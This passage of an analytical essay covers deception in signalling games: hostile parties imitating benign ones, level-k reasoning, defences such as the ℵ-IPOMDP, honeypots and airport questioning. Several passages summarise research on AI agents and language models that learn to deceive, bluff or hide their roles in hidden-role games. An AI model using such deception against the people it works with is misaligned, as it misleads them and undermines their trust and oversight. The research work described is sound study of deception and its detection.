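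A refusal remains slightly informative, but its likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.9, which is never enough to move the belief past the threshold. In other games, the signal carries no information at all. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, find that an informed party reveals nothing when its interests are completely opposed to the other side's. *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (2026) describes an equilibrium in which everyone tells the health authority that they are following the rules, whether or not they are. The authority's belief stays at its prior, so it has to infer what people are doing from hospital admissions.

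Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that a mixed strategy can also describe a population in which each member always makes the same choice. Here 81% of hostile captains might always obey and 19% always refuse. If more of them refused, the observer would stop every refuser, and hostile captains would do better by obeying. If fewer refused, the observer would stop no refusers, and hostile captains would do better by refusing. The exact figures depend on both sides noticing such changes and reacting to them, which real patrols and smugglers may do slowly or badly.

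They also depend on neither side being able to commit in advance. Suppose the observer could commit to stopping exactly 19% of refusers. Refusing would be worth 81 to a hostile party, slightly more than obeying, so all hostile parties would refuse and the observer would stop 19% of them. Its expected loss would fall to about 4.2. But it would then face 5 hostile refusers for every 9.5 benign ones, so a refuser would be hostile with probability 34.5%, and the observer would want to stop every one. Nobody would believe the commitment unless something held the observer to it.

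The hostile side could gain from commitment too. If a commander committed his captains to refusing exactly 18% of the time, the observer's belief that a refuser was hostile would be 8.7%, just under the threshold. The observer would then let all refusers pass, and the captains would average 83.6 instead of 80. This fits a more general result by Kazıklı and colleagues, who give conditions under which an informed party does better by randomising its signals.

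### Is it deception if the observer expects it?

Sahbane and colleagues' definition of deception covers a hostile party that obeys. The observer treats the party as it would treat one it had seen to be benign. The party knows it isn't benign, and it would have skipped the detour if it had been sure of getting through.

One can object that the observer in this equilibrium has no false beliefs. It knows the strategies, and when it sees a party obey, it assigns a 4.5% probability to hostility, which matches the true share of obedient parties that are hostile. The economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel (2019) discusses in *Lying and Deception in Games*, hold that false beliefs of the kind deception requires are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". On this view, imitation deprives the observer of information but does not mislead it on average.

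The numbers support the objection even if we consider only encounters with hostile parties. In 81% of these, the observer ends up assigning a 4.5% probability to hostility, and in the other 19% it assigns 9.1%. The average is 5.4%, slightly above the prior of 5%, so the observer's belief still moves a little towards the truth on average. If no hostile party pretended to be benign, the average would be 23.9%, so imitation removes nearly all of the evidence.

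But imitation can do harm even when it is predictable. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, say that a predictable bias cannot deceive a rational receiver. This is easy to see with exaggeration. If all job applicants overstate their experience by two years, an employer can subtract two years and recover the truth. The observer can't correct for imitation this way, because knowing that some obedient parties are hostile doesn't help it pick them out.

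Sobel rejects the objection because he thinks it uses the wrong comparison. He counts a message or action as deceptive if another one would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. A hostile party that obeys leaves the observer's belief that it is hostile at 4.5%, when refusing would have raised it to 9.1%. Obeying is therefore deceptive, even though the observer knows how often hostile parties obey. Sobel accepts that a rational receiver is not deceived "on average", but thinks it can still be deceived on particular occasions.

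In poker, for example, good players know that some large bets come from poor hands, and they still fold to some of these bluffs. Sobel also describes an audit game that closely resembles the running example. A party in a good state reports it honestly, and a party in a bad state sometimes claims to be in a good one. The other side checks these claims only when checking takes few resources. Some false claims succeed even though everyone's beliefs are correct given the strategies.

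Sobel's definition allows the objection in one case. If the observer would believe the same thing after any response, the party has no influence over that belief, so no response is deceptive. For example, people could not deceive a health authority that ignored everything they told it, though it would be ignorant.

Fallis and Lewis argue that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate than they were before. Their hardest case is the firefly genus *Photuris*, whose females copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the mimicry was new, a male that saw the flash wrongly became more confident of finding a mate. Once males have adapted, the flash rules out an empty patch of forest but does not change the odds of a mate relative to a predator.

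Fallis and Lewis compare this to a street performer who has hidden a ball under one of three cups. Lifting an empty cup makes each of the other two more likely to hold the ball, including the one that is also empty, but nobody would call that being misled. They conclude that the adapted firefly's predator is "sneaky" and not deceptive, though they concede that it seems deceptive. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they propose a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead.

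Their original test gives different results for the two games in this section. In the war game, the opponent's belief is 90% both before and after the weak signaller defends, so the opponent has not been misled. In the running example, an obeyed order lowers the belief that the party is hostile from 5% to 4.5%. If the party is hostile, this moves the belief away from the truth, so obeying is misleading. It would be strange if a change of half a percentage point decided whether a hostile party had deceived anyone.

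Zack M. Davis's blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* asks whether imitation stops being deceptive once everyone expects it and allows for it. To look for an answer, Davis follows the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett in deriving a signal's meaning from the situations in which both sides want to communicate. The firefly's flash means "mate" because male and female *Photinus* both benefit from its meaning that. The predator that imitates the flash exploits this convention without helping to maintain it, and the convention would collapse if there were too many predators. Likewise, obeying an order means "I am harmless" because benign captains and observers both want it to.

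A commenter on the post showed that accuracy can be a poor measure of whether someone has been misled. In the example, a searcher knows that an object is equally likely to be north, east, south or west, and that two-thirds of witnesses tell the truth while the rest point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, but a malicious witness says "south". The lie makes the searcher more accurate, because it raises the probability they assign to north from a quarter to a third. But it also raises the probability they assign to south from a quarter to two-thirds, so they walk south.

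This is a good reason to judge imitation by its effect on decisions, and by that standard Sobel's comparison seems the right one for a single encounter. A hostile party that obeys avoids the 20% chance of being stopped that it would face if it refused. The argument from averages is instead about whether the observer would be better off without the probe. It is correct that the observer loses nothing by looking at the response, provided that the observer knows how often hostile parties imitate benign ones. An observer that still thinks they obey only 20% of the time will put the chance that an obedient party is hostile at 1.2% when it is actually 4.5%, and so will be misled on average as well.

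## When the observer has the wrong model of its opponent

In equilibrium, hostile parties refuse some orders only because the observer allows for the possibility that they will imitate harmless parties by obeying. An observer that expects no imitation stops everyone who refuses, so a hostile party does best by always obeying.

### Confident error

We can call this observer naive, and call an observer sophisticated if it knows how hostile parties really behave. If all hostile parties obey, a hostile party is slightly more likely to obey than a benign one, because 10% of benign parties fail to obey. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or 1.11, so when a party obeys, the sophisticated observer raises its belief that the party is hostile from 5% to 5.5%. The naive observer still uses the old ratio of 2/9 and lowers its belief to 1.2%.

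Further orders make the error worse. After three obeyed orders, the naive observer puts the probability of hostility at 0.06%, when it is actually 6.7%.

The naive observer lets every hostile party through and still stops the benign parties that fail to obey. Its expected loss is 5.95, with 5 from misses and 0.95 from false alarms. It would lose only 5 if it gave no orders and let everyone pass.

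*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a listener whose conclusions depend on its own estimate of how the speaker behaves. The naive observer's error comes from a bad estimate of this kind, not from Bayes' rule, which has no step for checking the estimate.

### Depth of reasoning

Before it obeys, the hostile party has to work out what the observer will infer. Researchers describe how many layers of such reasoning an agent can manage as its depth. A level-0 agent treats the other side's behaviour as fixed, as the naive observer does. A level-1 agent assumes that its opponent is at level 0 and chooses its actions accordingly, a level-2 agent assumes that its opponent is at level 1, and so on. In the running example this gives:

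| Agent | What it expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| level-0 observer | hostile parties obey 20% of the time | stops refusers |
| level-1 hostile party | the observer stops refusers | always obeys |
| level-2 observer | hostile parties always obey | lets everyone pass |
| level-3 hostile party | the observer lets everyone pass | always refuses |
| level-4 observer | hostile parties always refuse | stops refusers |

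The level-4 observer does the same thing as the naive one. This works very well against the level-3 parties it expects, because it catches all of them and loses only 0.95 to false alarms. But it loses 5.95 against level-1 parties, even though it reasons three levels deeper than they do. Deeper reasoning helps only if the observer is right about how deeply its opponent reasons, and even then it may not help much. The level-2 observer models level-1 parties correctly, but this only lets it avoid the loss from false alarms.

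Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process. Unlike in the ordinary version, the decision-maker also has beliefs about the other agent, including what that agent wants, what it can see and what it believes. After each move, the decision-maker

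1. predicts what each possible version of the other agent would have done;
2. gives more weight to the versions whose predicted behaviour fits what it observed;
3. works out what each version will have seen in turn, and how this will have changed that version's beliefs.

The last step lets an agent steer its opponent. In this framework, an agent cannot read or directly change its opponent's beliefs, but it can choose its actions based on what the opponent will infer from them. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) applies this idea to defending computer networks. An intruder who overreacts to warning signs is easier to mislead because the defender can plant such signs.

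Beliefs about beliefs could continue forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut them off at a finite level. The amount of computation still grows quickly with the level. If an agent considers ten models of its opponent at each level, it has to solve on the order of 1,000 ordinary decision problems at level 3.

The cut-off also makes every agent vulnerable to an opponent that reasons more deeply. That opponent's plans depend on a full model of the agent, so the agent would have to model an opponent that is modelling it to predict those plans. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this difficulty to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, where self-reference makes a complete answer impossible.

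*AVCORP* (2026), a collection of deceptive statements labelled with the reasoning behind them, cites evidence that people mostly reason only one or two levels deep. This may be enough to lie well. In *Designing good deception*, Oey, Schachner and Vul argue that people weigh what a lie would gain them against how plausible it would sound, assuming that the listener is rational too.

### Rescue the General

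In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) tried to train agents to mislead others in this way. In the main version of their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. A red soldier tries to find and kill the general, while a green soldier cuts wood. The soldiers can only move and shoot, and only the red soldier can see which side the others are on.

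In half of the training runs, red earned a bonus for hiding its role. The program estimated the factor by which each action would multiply another soldier's belief in red's true role, and the bonus was minus the logarithm of this factor. In the running example, obeying an order multiplies the naive observer's belief that the party is hostile by 0.23, which would earn a hostile party a bonus of about 1.5. Refusing multiplies it by 5.9, which would bring a penalty of about 1.8. Red received no penalty for acting naturally when nobody was around to see it.

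By the end of training, blue soldiers assigned an average probability of 0.617 to the other players' true roles if red had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 if it had not. A blue soldier that knew only how many players each side had would score 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing, as happens to the naive observer. But the margins of error are 0.08 and 0.07, so neither result is clearly different from 0.659.

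Red gained little from this. Its average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2, where −10 is a defeat and 10 a victory, and blue still learned to win. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive.

Green disguised itself, although it had no bonus either. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to disguise itself to survive. If so, imitation changes how harmless players behave. The running example leaves out this possibility because it fixes the behaviour of benign parties.

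Later work studies language models. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) has the models play Avalon, a board game with hidden roles. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports that poker-playing agents aimed bluffs at opponents they expected to fold, but only when the agents had memory.

### Noticing that the model does not fit

An agent may notice that its predictions are failing even if it can't understand how its opponent is deceiving it. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this idea.

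The test was a repeated bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver is at level 0 and believes that the sender is one of three simple types. One type makes random offers. The other two are self-interested, so they start low and raise their offers after a rejection. One stops when it would keep only half of the money, and the other when it would keep only a tenth. A receiver that believes the sender is self-interested has reason to reject low offers, because the next one will be higher. If it believes the sender is random, it accepts any offer, because rejecting one doesn't improve the next.

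A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple self-interested sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so even a long run of low ones is not evidence against the sender being random. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

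Alon and colleagues set four conditions for calling this deception. The deceiver must do at least as well as it would by being honest. The victim must consider a false type at least as probable as the true one, and must make a worse choice as a result. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim. The last condition would exclude the equilibrium of the running example, where the observer fully understands what hostile parties are doing.

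The defence has five steps:

1. For each type of sender it can imagine, the receiver simulates 200 versions of the game so far.
2. It compares the pattern of the real offers with the simulated ones. It does this by compressing each sequence with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more, so a sender that keeps repeating one low offer stands out from a random one.
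3. It compares its total winnings with those in the simulated games.
4. If either result is too far from the middle of the simulated results, it rules out that type for the rest of the game.
5. Once it has ruled out every type, it ignores its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In this game, it rejects all further offers.

Rejecting every offer also leaves the receiver with nothing, but it works as a threat. The level-1 sender can simulate the receiver and its checks, so it can predict what would trigger the rejections. In the tests, the sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some more generous. With one group of settings, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

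The other test was a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two games, and the column player has to infer which one from the rows that a better-informed row player chooses. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

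In game 1, a simple row player chooses the top row, which is better on average. The column player infers that this is game 1, chooses the middle column and loses nothing. A level-1 row player starts with the bottom row, so the column player thinks this is game 2, chooses the left column and loses 4. But a level-2 column player recognizes the bluff and chooses the right column, which makes the bluffer lose 2.

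The level-1 bluffer can't model such an opponent and attributes its odd choices to noise. When Alon and colleagues gave the bluffer their defence, it detected that the choices were too odd to be noise and switched to the row whose worst outcome was least bad. In game 1 that is the top row, which an honest player would have chosen anyway, and both players then got 0.

### The price of unwarranted distrust

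The defence often raises false alarms against senders that really are random. With the loosest settings reported, a result passes if it falls within the middle 80% of the simulated results. A random sender therefore has up to a 20% chance of failing each check in any round, and it has to pass both checks in all 12 rounds because the receiver never reconsiders. False alarms ended fewer than half of the games at these settings, but nearly all at the strictest.

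A receiver that accepts everything from a random sender gets 0.5 per round on average. With the defence, it got about 0.4 at best. Against the deceptive sender willing to keep as little as a tenth, the best settings raised the receiver's winnings from 0.1 to about 0.2. Against the more demanding deceptive sender, most settings left the receiver with less than 0.1, although the sender lost a lot too. Because the defence added at most about 0.1 per round against deceivers and took away at least that much against random senders, it is worth having, judged by the receiver's winnings, only if deceivers are at least as common as random senders.

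Distrust can also make people ignore good advice, and the same seems to be true of language models. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others. When the warnings were honest, 44% of the agents that expressed scepticism entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the rest. This is only a correlation, but it isn't explained by agents resisting a warning about a room they had already been given, because those agents were less sceptical than the others.

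Alon and colleagues' defence would be hard to use within a single encounter in the running example. They argue that a deceiver must at some point depart from the behaviour it imitates to profit. Here, a hostile party does only what benign parties do until the observer has let it pass.

Over many encounters, however, the naive observer could discover that its model is wrong. It expects 13.5% of parties to refuse, but only 9.5% do if all hostile parties obey. In 1,000 encounters, it would see about 95 refusals instead of 135, a gap too large to attribute to chance. If the observer can inspect the parties it stops, it could find out much sooner. It expects about 30% of them to be hostile, so the chance of finding ten harmless ones in a row should be only 3%.

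After discovering that its model is wrong, the observer would do better to ignore the responses and let everyone pass than to stop everyone. Stopping everyone has the least bad worst outcome, which was the criterion in the game with rows and columns, but its expected loss is 9.5, worse than the 5.95 the observer loses while deceived. The discovery is a reason to stop trusting obedience, but it is hardly evidence that any particular party is hostile.

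### Players who see different games

It has never occurred to the naive observer that hostile parties might imitate benign ones. Harsanyi's method can't represent this unawareness, because it assumes that everyone knows the full list of types and the probability of each.

Hypergames drop the assumption that all players see the same game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, describe a hypergame as a collection of games, one for each player. Each game consists of that player's beliefs about who is taking part, what everyone can do, and which outcomes everyone prefers. A hypergame is first-level if no player realises that the others see a different game, and second-level if at least one does. A naive observer facing a hostile party that understands the observer's mistake is in a second-level hypergame.

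In the survey's example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, but one of them doesn't know that scissors exists. To that player, paper always seems the best choice because it beats rock and ties with itself. An opponent who knows this can choose scissors and win every time. Trencsenyi and colleagues liken the example to a classic hypergame study of the fall of France in 1940, when the main German attack came through the Ardennes, a route that French commanders had largely discounted.

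*Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) contrasts players in Harsanyi's games, who "know that they do not know", with misinformed players, who "do not know that they do not know". More evidence alone doesn't fix this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. If the observer gave imitation even a small probability at the start, it would be playing a Harsanyi game and could learn from the missing refusals. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (2021) points out that deception often exploits what a player is unaware of.

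Hidden roles alone don't make a game a hypergame. Aitchison and colleagues say that Rescue the General can be seen as one because the players don't know each other's roles. But their model assumes that everyone knows which roles exist and how each behaves, a case that Harsanyi's method handles. The survey classes their work as inspired by hypergames but lacking an explicit hypergame model.

Hypergames are also hard to use in practice. Of the 49 studies in the survey, only 15 tested a working system in realistic conditions, and 9 of those simplified the theory.

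A mistaken view of the game can last a long time. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) notes that the solution of a hypergame can be stable even when the players misperceive the game. A naive patrol that stops ships for refusing its orders will see most ships obey, much as it expected. If it never finds out which of the obedient ships were carrying contraband, it may see no reason to change its mind.

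## Probes that are costly to answer falsely

Even an observer that models its opponents correctly gains nothing from ordering a party to change course, because a hostile party loses only 20 by obeying and gains 100 by getting through. The observer needs a probe where a hostile party would lose more by imitating a harmless one than it would gain by getting through.

### The separation condition

A probe separates the types if two things are true of the response that benign parties give:

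- a hostile party would lose more by giving that response than it would gain by getting through;
- a benign party loses less by giving it than it gains by getting through, and preferably very little.

The first condition stops hostile parties from imitating benign ones, and the second stops benign parties from refusing or going home. A requirement that is equally burdensome for everyone tends to fail one of the two. If a harbour patrol makes every boat wait offshore for a week, it will probably drive away the fishermen before the smugglers, who have more to gain by getting in. Making every boat wait until daylight would delay a yacht by a few hours but deprive a raiding party of the darkness it was relying on.

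The same difference makes a diploma informative in Spence's model of the job market. If everyone found it equally hard to get one and wanted the higher wage equally, employers could learn nothing about ability from diplomas.

In the running example, we can raise the amount a hostile party loses by obeying and leave everything else alone:

| Hostile party's loss from obeying | Refusers stopped | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Hostile party's expected payoff | Observer's expected loss |
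|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 3.8% | 2% | 80 | 5 |
| 50 | 50% | 9.5% | 5% | 50 | 5 |
| 90 | 90% | 17.1% | 9% | 10 | 5 |
| more than 100 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0 | 0.95 |

If hostile parties lose less than 100 by obeying, they obey 81% of the time regardless of the exact loss, because that share depends on the observer's payoffs, which haven't changed. The observer stops more refusers as the loss from obeying grows. This catches more hostile parties, but the extra false alarms exactly cancel the gain.

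Above 100, obeying leaves a hostile party worse off than being stopped, so it refuses and the observer catches it. The detection rate is higher than the 80% the observer achieved when nobody pretended, because no hostile party now obeys. The remaining loss of 0.95 comes entirely from benign parties that fail to obey.

An order that lowers a hostile party's payoff by 90 protects the observer no better than one that lowers it by 20, but an order slightly harsher than 90 removes four-fifths of the observer's loss. It is therefore dangerous to underestimate what a hostile party gains by getting through. If that gain is really 150, an order that lowers the party's payoff by 110 leaves the observer's loss at 5.

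A second check makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose a later inspection catches 40% of the hostile parties that obey. Obeying then gives a hostile party at most a 60% chance of getting through, worth at most 60, so any order that subtracts more than 60 from its payoff will separate the types.

A probe that falls short of the condition may still deter some hostile parties from coming. If the probe lowers their payoff by 90, they can expect only 10 from the encounter, and the fuel or risk involved in getting there may outweigh that. If half of them stayed away, the observer's total loss would halve. But once there is less than about one hostile party for every 95 benign ones, a refusal no longer justifies stopping anyone, and approaching becomes worthwhile for hostile parties again.

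### When imitation becomes cheap

A signal that separates the types can stop separating them if a new technology makes it easier to fake. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs with a short written proposal and a price. They measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. In their model, able workers find it easier to write a tailored proposal, so they put more effort into it, and employers can treat the tailoring as a sign of ability.

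Before language models came into wide use, employers treated a tailored job proposal as a signal that was hard to fake. A one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. After language models became widespread, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the hiring site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

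Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signal. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because workers who could no longer compete on quality competed on price, but an observer guarding a harbour has no lower price to make up for a lost signal.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large online labour platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. They turned instead to workers' job histories, which take years to build and so are still hard to imitate.

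### Detours that cost time

Movement is harder to fake than text, because a vehicle that pretends to be going somewhere else has to spend time heading there. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) calculated how much an attacker gains from deception under this constraint. Their attacker travels across a map towards one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which. The defender knows the attacker is hostile, so the attacker is hiding its destination rather than pretending to be benign.

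The defender receives resources at a constant rate while the attacker moves. After each move, the defender must permanently commit the new resources to one of the two goals. The attacker wants as few resources as possible to be at its true goal when it arrives. If the defender knew that goal, it would send everything there, and the attacker would do best to take the shortest route. A detour helps the attacker only if it misdirects more resources than the defender gains from the extra time.

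The defender's equilibrium rule is surprisingly simple. It watches the attacker's distance from the goal that seemed likelier at the outset, and sends the latest resources there with probability

new progress towards the likelier goal ÷ length of the move.

New progress is how much closer the attacker gets than it has ever been. If a move of length 2 makes 1 unit of new progress, the defender chooses the more likely goal half the time. If the attacker goes sideways or doubles back, the defender chooses the other goal.

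Multiplying that probability by the length of the move gives the expected resources for the more likely goal, which equal the new progress. Over the whole journey, these add up to the attacker's starting distance, whatever route it took. An attacker bound for the more likely goal therefore can't gain by deception against this rule. The rule is a best reply to the beliefs that the attacker's strategy produces, but the defender doesn't have to calculate a belief to use it.

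An attacker bound for the less likely goal can gain. It always takes the path that does best against the rule. That path may start toward the likelier goal. An attacker bound for the likelier goal follows the same path at first, then leaves it at one of two points, chosen at random.

Suppose the prior is 60% for the likelier goal and 40% for the other, and a third of the attackers bound for the likelier goal leave the path at the first point. Of every 100 original attackers, 40 bound for each goal remain on the path, so the defender's belief is 50% and it has no reason to prefer either goal. Hostile parties in the running example do the same when they refuse just often enough to keep the observer at its threshold.

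On a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, the equilibrium defender got an average of 11.4 units of resources to the true goal. Rostobaya and colleagues compared it with a defender that assumes attackers prefer short routes and always sends resources to whichever goal looks likelier on that assumption. The second defender averaged 11. The difference is small, but the attacker wasn't trying to exploit the second defender's assumption, and one that did could only have lowered that defender's average.

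They also tested two standard ways of deceiving an observer through movement. In one, the attacker keeps both goals about equally plausible for as long as it can. In the other, called exaggeration, it heads for the false goal to make the defender believe that goal is the real one. Over 200 random maps at each obstacle density, both did worse than the equilibrium strategy, and exaggeration did worst.

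As obstacles became denser, the attacker gained less from deception on average, but the results varied more from map to map. Obstacles that force the routes to the two goals apart early expose the attacker, while those that keep the routes together help it hide. A defender that can choose where to put its barriers should therefore place them so that the routes split early.

### Measuring deception by what it costs the other side

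The study compared maps by the value of information, here the share of its payoff that the defender loses by not knowing the attacker's goal. This measures how deception changes the defender's decisions, not just its beliefs.

*Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) extended the measure to a game where both players have secrets. A blue player crosses a road network to a destination only it knows. A red player slows roads, and only red knows which changes it can make. Each learns about the other by watching, so every move may reveal something about the mover's secret.

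Such a game has far too many strategies to list. The algorithm starts with one simple strategy for each player and repeats three steps:

1. It solves the small game in which players can use only the strategies found so far.
2. It works out each player's best reply to that solution in the full game.
3. If either reply gains more than a small set amount, it adds the replies to the list and starts again.

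The method normally requires a game of limited length, but blue could wander forever. Rostobaya and colleagues therefore give each player a default for situations the small game doesn't cover. By default, blue takes the route that would be shortest if every road were at its slowest, and red leaves the roads alone. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that the algorithm then stops after finitely many rounds, at a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by more than the set amount.

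In their example, blue's expected travel cost depends on who has a secret:

| Who has a secret | Blue's expected travel cost |
|---|---|
| nobody | 18.8 |
| only blue | 14.7 |
| only red | 20.3 |
| both | 18.4 |

Blue's secret is worth 22% of the travel cost when only blue has one. When red has one too, the value of blue's falls to 9%, while the value of red's rises from 8% to 25%. Rostobaya and colleagues prove in general that if one player's secret becomes more valuable because the other player also has one, the other player's secret becomes less valuable.

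Here too, red had to give up an advantage at first to deceive blue. When only red had a secret, the version of red with the more damaging option avoided using it early on, so as to look like the other version, and used it later. Blue's belief stayed at its prior throughout. Red only needed to keep blue from changing its route, not to make blue as uncertain as possible.

### Baiting intruders

A probe can also offer a hostile party something it wants. Network defenders do this with honeypots, which are decoy computers that hold nothing of value. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020), in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, built a defender that uses a honeypot to find out what an intruder is after. The defender plans with Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive decision process, so it tracks what the intruder probably believes.

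The intruder is one of three types. One steals private data, one tampers with data that a business depends on, and one tries to gain lasting control of the machine. They are hard to tell apart early on because the defender can't see clearly from the system logs what an intruder is searching for. The defender can plant decoy private or business files, add weaknesses to the machine, or mislead the intruder about what it has permission to do. To pass for another type, an intruder that steals private data would have to leave behind the files it came for.

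In 30 simulated intrusions, the defender first misled the intruder about its permissions, watched what it did next, and then planted bait to match. This kept intruders busy for 5.9 steps on average, and the defender had often identified their type with near certainty after six steps. A honeypot without decoys held them for 4.3 steps, too few to identify them from the logs. A honeypot with every decoy in place from the start held them for only 3.3 steps, because intruders found files of the wrong kind, suspected a trap and left.

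The approach also worked on a real computer, though less precisely, because the logs were harder to read. But the intruders were programs that followed fixed plans and didn't try to disguise their type. They also began with no suspicion of decoys. When Shinde and colleagues gave the intruder an initial 10% belief that decoys were in use, it often left quickly. The experiment shows that well-chosen bait reveals the type of an unsuspecting intruder, but the problem in the running example is much harder.

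### Questions at the airport

Airport security provides a better test of probing people who are trying to deceive. On some flights, agents ask every passenger a fixed list of questions and watch for suspicious signs such as sweating or agitation. The psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando designed an alternative called controlled cognitive engagement. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2014), they described it as "demanding for liars, but straightforward for truth-tellers", which is nearly the separation condition.

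The method looks like small talk. The agent first puts the passenger at ease and notes how they normally speak. The agent then asks open questions to get the passenger to commit to an account of themselves, and further questions to test it. Someone who claims to have studied at Oxford, for example, might be asked how to get from the railway station to the university. A real graduate can answer easily, but an impostor has to invent something the agent might be able to check, and tends to become evasive. The agent goes through this cycle three times in about three minutes.

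Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, tested the method on working agents who did not know which passengers were part of the study. Bower, in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents at seven large European airports to two weeks of training, which all but two passed. The other 83 kept watching for suspicious signs.

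Over eight months, 204 mock passengers tried to get past the agents with a false background. They had a week to prepare and were paid about $95, or twice that if they succeeded. Real passengers outnumbered them a thousand to one, so agents couldn't do well just by suspecting more people.

Agents using the new method caught 66% of the mock passengers, while those watching for suspicious signs caught about 5%. Both groups flagged less than 1% of real passengers, so the higher detection rate doesn't seem to have come from flagging more people. Nobody knows how many of the flagged real passengers were lying, so the false alarm rate is uncertain, though it can't be much above 1%.

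Even so, most of the people flagged would be honest if liars were as rare as they were in the trial. If agents screened 100,000 honest passengers and 100 liars, and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, the new method would flag 66 liars and 1,000 honest people. About 6% of those flagged would be liars, compared with 0.5% under the old method. Since a flag leads only to a closer search, 6% may well be good enough.

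The second half of the separation condition seems to hold as well. Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening*, surveyed 120 real passengers at Heathrow, half screened by CCE and half by the old method. The CCE passengers said about eight times as many words, but their interviews did not take significantly longer. They rated their enjoyment 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1 in the other group, and found the screening no less acceptable.

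### How far to trust the airport result

Mark Frank, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, told Bower that the trial may have been unfair to the older method. Mock passengers didn't risk arrest, so they may not have shown the involuntary signs of fear agents were looking for. This is a reasonable objection to the older method's 5%, but it doesn't explain the 66% for questioning. Real fear might even make the questions harder to answer.

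In *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (Inside Science, 2014), Tim Levine, who studies deception, called the results "jaw-dropping" and thought airports should adopt the method at once, although he doubted that the interviews were as easy for honest passengers as the researchers believed. Judee Burgoon, another specialist, wanted more validation first.

Ormerod and Dando also have a commercial interest in the method, which they market through a company. In slides for a talk at Northeastern University in May 2015, also titled *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, they gave detection rates of 63% in January 2012 and 74% in June, against 3% and 0% for the older method. These figures favour their method, as Bower's do, but Bower dates the trial to 2013 and reports 204 participants in all, while the slides mention 200 per method.

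In their 2020 paper, the evidence for the method still comes from their own field trials. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) tested part of it separately in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*. Sixty students carried out an errand on a university campus, and another 60 pretended that they had. Ten interviewers asked either predictable questions or ones the students were unlikely to expect, such as where some boxes had stood in relation to the door. The unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance, but people who read the transcripts afterwards judged better when the questions had been unexpected.

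This weakens the explanation for the airport result more than the result itself. The campus interviewers were doctoral students working from a fixed list of questions, whereas the airport agents had two weeks of training and based each question on the previous answer. Surprise alone may do little, and liars may get into difficulty only when someone follows up. Either way, the evidence for a very large effect comes from one team.

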